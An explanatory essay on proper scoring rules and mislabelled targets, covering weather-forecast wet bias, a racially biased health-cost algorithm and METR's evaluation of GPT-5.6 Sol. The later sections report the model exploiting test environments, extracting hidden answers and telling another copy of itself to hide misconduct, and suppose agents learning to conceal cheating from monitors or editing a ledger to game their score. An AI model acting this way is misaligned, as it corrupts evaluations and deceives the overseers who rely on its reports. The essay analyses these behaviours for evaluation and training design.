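This error barely affects the Brier score. The same-day forecasts scored 0.095, while always reporting the overall frequency of rain would have scored 0.148. Replacing every 20% with 5.5% would have improved the score by only 0.006, even though 20% was more than three times too high.

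The checking method may have exaggerated the same-day bias. The company's figures were for 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., but Bickel and Kim collected them in the late morning and ignored any rain that had fallen earlier. If the figures still covered the whole period, they would look too high. Next-day forecasts avoid this problem, and their bias was smaller, at 3.4 points.

### Viewers or software?

The statistician Nate Silver offers a commercial explanation for the bias in an article quoted in Curry's *The weatherman is not a moron* (2012). He argues that people don't mind an unexpected fine day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, told him that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble". In a longer extract in Sharp's *Tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), Silver attributes the pattern, which the industry calls "wet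 bias", to numerous commercial forecasters.

Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim understand the company's procedure, and their explanation involves software rather than viewers. Forecasters changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of entering a probability. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying figures that would match the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% matched a dry forecast, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent.

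The pattern of errors helps somewhat in choosing between the two explanations. If the company treated a missed shower as worse than a false warning, it would need to put a weight of about 4.3 on rainy days to report a true risk of 5.5% as 20%, by the formula for weighted Brier penalties in the section on scoring rules. With the same weight, a report of 40% would mean a true risk of only 13%, but rain followed those reports about as often as stated. The software explanation fits better because it predicts errors mainly at the low end. However, viewers might get angry about rain only on days they expected to be dry, in which case a company trying to please them would also inflate only the low figures.

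The same-day bias was 8.6 points from April to September and 2.9 points in the other months. This difference does not settle the question either, because people plan more picnics in summer, but forecasters may also have more reason then to add "isolated thunder".

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) explains that The Weather Channel deliberately distorted its forecasts by avoiding a 50% chance of rain, because it believed users would take that figure as a sign of ignorance. In the earlier study, the site's forecasts for eight days ahead included 4,082 reports of 60% and only 95 of 50%. Where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast is a strong and useful warning. Reports of 60% were far too high at long range, since rain followed even the highest nine-day forecasts no more than 32% of the time.

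### Comparison with the National Weather Service

If commercial pressure caused the wet bias, the US National Weather Service, a government agency, should not show it. Bickel and colleagues compared the two services as part of a study of almost 13 million forecasts made for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. The table gives the average reported chance of rain minus the observed frequency, in percentage points.

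| Days ahead | Weather Service, October–March | Weather Channel, October–March | Weather Service, April–September | Weather Channel, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | +3.2 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | −3.1 | +1.5 | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −5.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | −2.6 |

The Weather Service's figures were too low in every row, partly because of how its website displayed them. The site never showed a 0% chance of rain and seldom showed 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero, as they thought most users would, so many honest estimates of 10% probably entered the data as zero.

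The Weather Service was nevertheless the better forecaster. In the cooler months, its next-day Brier score was 47% better than the score for always reporting the overall frequency of rain, and The Weather Channel's was 42% better. The Weather Service had the advantage of a slightly shorter lead time in western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the two services forecast the same hours. Its bias was often larger than The Weather Channel's, so a small average bias is poor evidence of a good forecaster.

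The Weather Channel's wet bias had meanwhile become much smaller. In the warmer months, the bias in its next-day forecasts was 6.4 points in the first study and 0.6 in the second. In two regional tables from the second study, *TWC Southeast* (2011) and *TWC West* (2011), it rained about 17% and 16% of the time after forecasts of 20%, averaged over all the days ahead. Viewers presumably still disliked getting wet, so their preferences alone cannot easily explain the change. But the two studies are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the second used different locations and left out same-day forecasts, which had produced the figure of 5.5%.

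### A health score that predicted cost

The rain forecasters could check their forecasts against the right outcome. A score widely used in American health care accurately predicted a different outcome from the one hospitals needed.

Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one commercial product, which covered about 70 million patients a year according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. The product predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score at or above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. Patients between the 55th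 and 96th percentiles could join depending on their doctor's advice.

The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among those at very high risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. The true gap may be larger, because chronic illnesses are usually recorded only after a diagnosis, and people with poor access to doctors are less likely to get one.

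The score understated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Even equal spending did not mean equal need, since Black patients' costs more often came from urgent care, such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes a simulation that the researchers ran to estimate the effect on the programme. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

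### Accurate about the wrong outcome

A strictly proper scoring rule can produce the same bias. Suppose each patient in two groups has a 40% chance of serious illness next year, and a hospital trains a model to forecast whether each patient will have high costs, rewarding it according to its Brier score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious illness | 40% | 40% |
| Share of seriously ill patients who get expensive treatment | 90% | 60% |
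| Chance of high costs, and so the best report | 36% | 24% |

If the programme accepts everyone with a reported risk above 30%, it takes all of group A and none of group B. The model would lose reward by correcting this, because reporting 36% for group B would add 0.0144, the square of the 12-point error, to its average Brier loss.

Checking the forecasts against costs would not reveal the problem either, because the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for costs in both groups. The hospital would have to compare them with illness. Among patients with a reported risk of 36%, those in group B would have a 60% chance of serious illness, and those in group A would have a 40% chance. Obermeyer and colleagues found their gap in this way, by comparing the health of patients who had the same score.

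The hospital in the example can solve the problem by changing the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. If it keeps the same scoring rule but scores the model on serious illness instead of high costs, the best report is 40% for everyone.

A real hospital would find this harder, because its records of illness can also have gaps. The researchers tried several alternative algorithms and judged each by how much it reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients compared with other patients who had the same score. A new label probably couldn't achieve the 46.5% from their simulation, because the simulation used illnesses already on record, whereas a score has to predict illness.

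A bank can make the same mistake with loans. If it gives large clients extra time to pay but gives smaller ones none, the large clients will have fewer recorded defaults even if they run short of money just as often. A model rewarded for accuracy will then learn to report low risk for them. Before training, the bank should check whether a recorded default means the same thing for every kind of borrower.

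### An AI agent that cheated on its test

Unlike a weather forecaster, who cannot make it rain, an AI agent may be able to change how a test scores it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how well OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model runs.

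METR wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do the work, but its tests could check only whether a submission passed. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

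The estimated time horizon depends heavily on what METR does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 67% if the tester discards those attempts and 80% if the tester counts cheating as success. The time horizon is therefore below 16 hours by the first method and above it by the other two. For those two, the tester has to estimate how far above 16 hours it is, which is hard without enough longer tasks. METR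 says 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Whether cheating counts as failure also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks. Under METR's usual rule, which counts it as failure, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

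None of the three methods measures only what the model can do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates this ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and overestimates it if METR missed some of the cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures both programming skill and skill at cheating.

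METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores. Its staff also had to approve METR's post before publication because the evaluation used confidential information, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

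### When catching cheats teaches concealment

METR measured a finished model, so its score was not a training reward. A developer who trained on such a score would reward cheating whenever it was likely enough to succeed. Suppose an agent passes a task 40% of the time by honest work and 90% of the time by cheating, and any cheating that a monitor detects gets zero reward. If the monitor catches a fraction c of the cheating, the average reward for cheating is 0.9(1 − c), which is more than the 0.4 for honest work unless c is above about 56%. An agent that learns to hide its cheating lowers c, so training can reward concealment as well as cheating.

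GPT-5.6 Sol already showed signs of such behaviour. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed these incidents and had avoided training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model not to write it down. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to evade detection.

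A forecasting agent with access to records could exploit an accuracy reward in a similar way. Suppose a bank lets an agent update its loan ledger and also asks it for each borrower's default risk. The agent could report zero risk for every borrower and then extend every due date, so that no loan counts as overdue and its Brier score is perfect. The bank can prevent this by taking outcomes from records that the agent cannot edit and checking a sample of them against actual payments.

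### How far each case identifies a cause

The health-care study has the strongest causal evidence of the three. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the researchers had the algorithm's predictions, input data and objective. They therefore knew that the score targeted cost, without having to infer this from its errors.

Their data are less informative about why the health system spent less on Black patients. In an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus attribute the lower spending to systemic racism that made treatment harder to access. They explain that different causal models can fit the same dataset equally well, so researchers need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them. The simulation shows who would have entered the programme under a different rule, but not how much they would have benefited.

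METR observed the cheating directly, but testing a finished model cannot show which part of its training produced the behaviour. A model's reasoning gives some evidence of what happened during a task, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes reading it to find reward hacking in tests. METR concluded that the systems knew their behaviour was out of line, which rules out simple misunderstanding in those cases but not any particular cause in training. To find the cause, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and give them the same tasks. The developer would have to test different wordings of the instructions separately, because METR believes that wording also affects how often models cheat.

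The weather studies measure the bias most precisely but provide the least evidence about its cause. The Weather Channel and the Weather Service differed in both incentives and software, and no one changed one of these at The Weather Channel while keeping the other the same. The company could have tested the software's role cheaply by having its forecasters enter probabilities directly, instead of choosing a description, on randomly chosen days. If the wet bias had disappeared on those days, the software would have been the likely cause. If it had remained, the forecasters' wish to please viewers would have become a more likely explanation.
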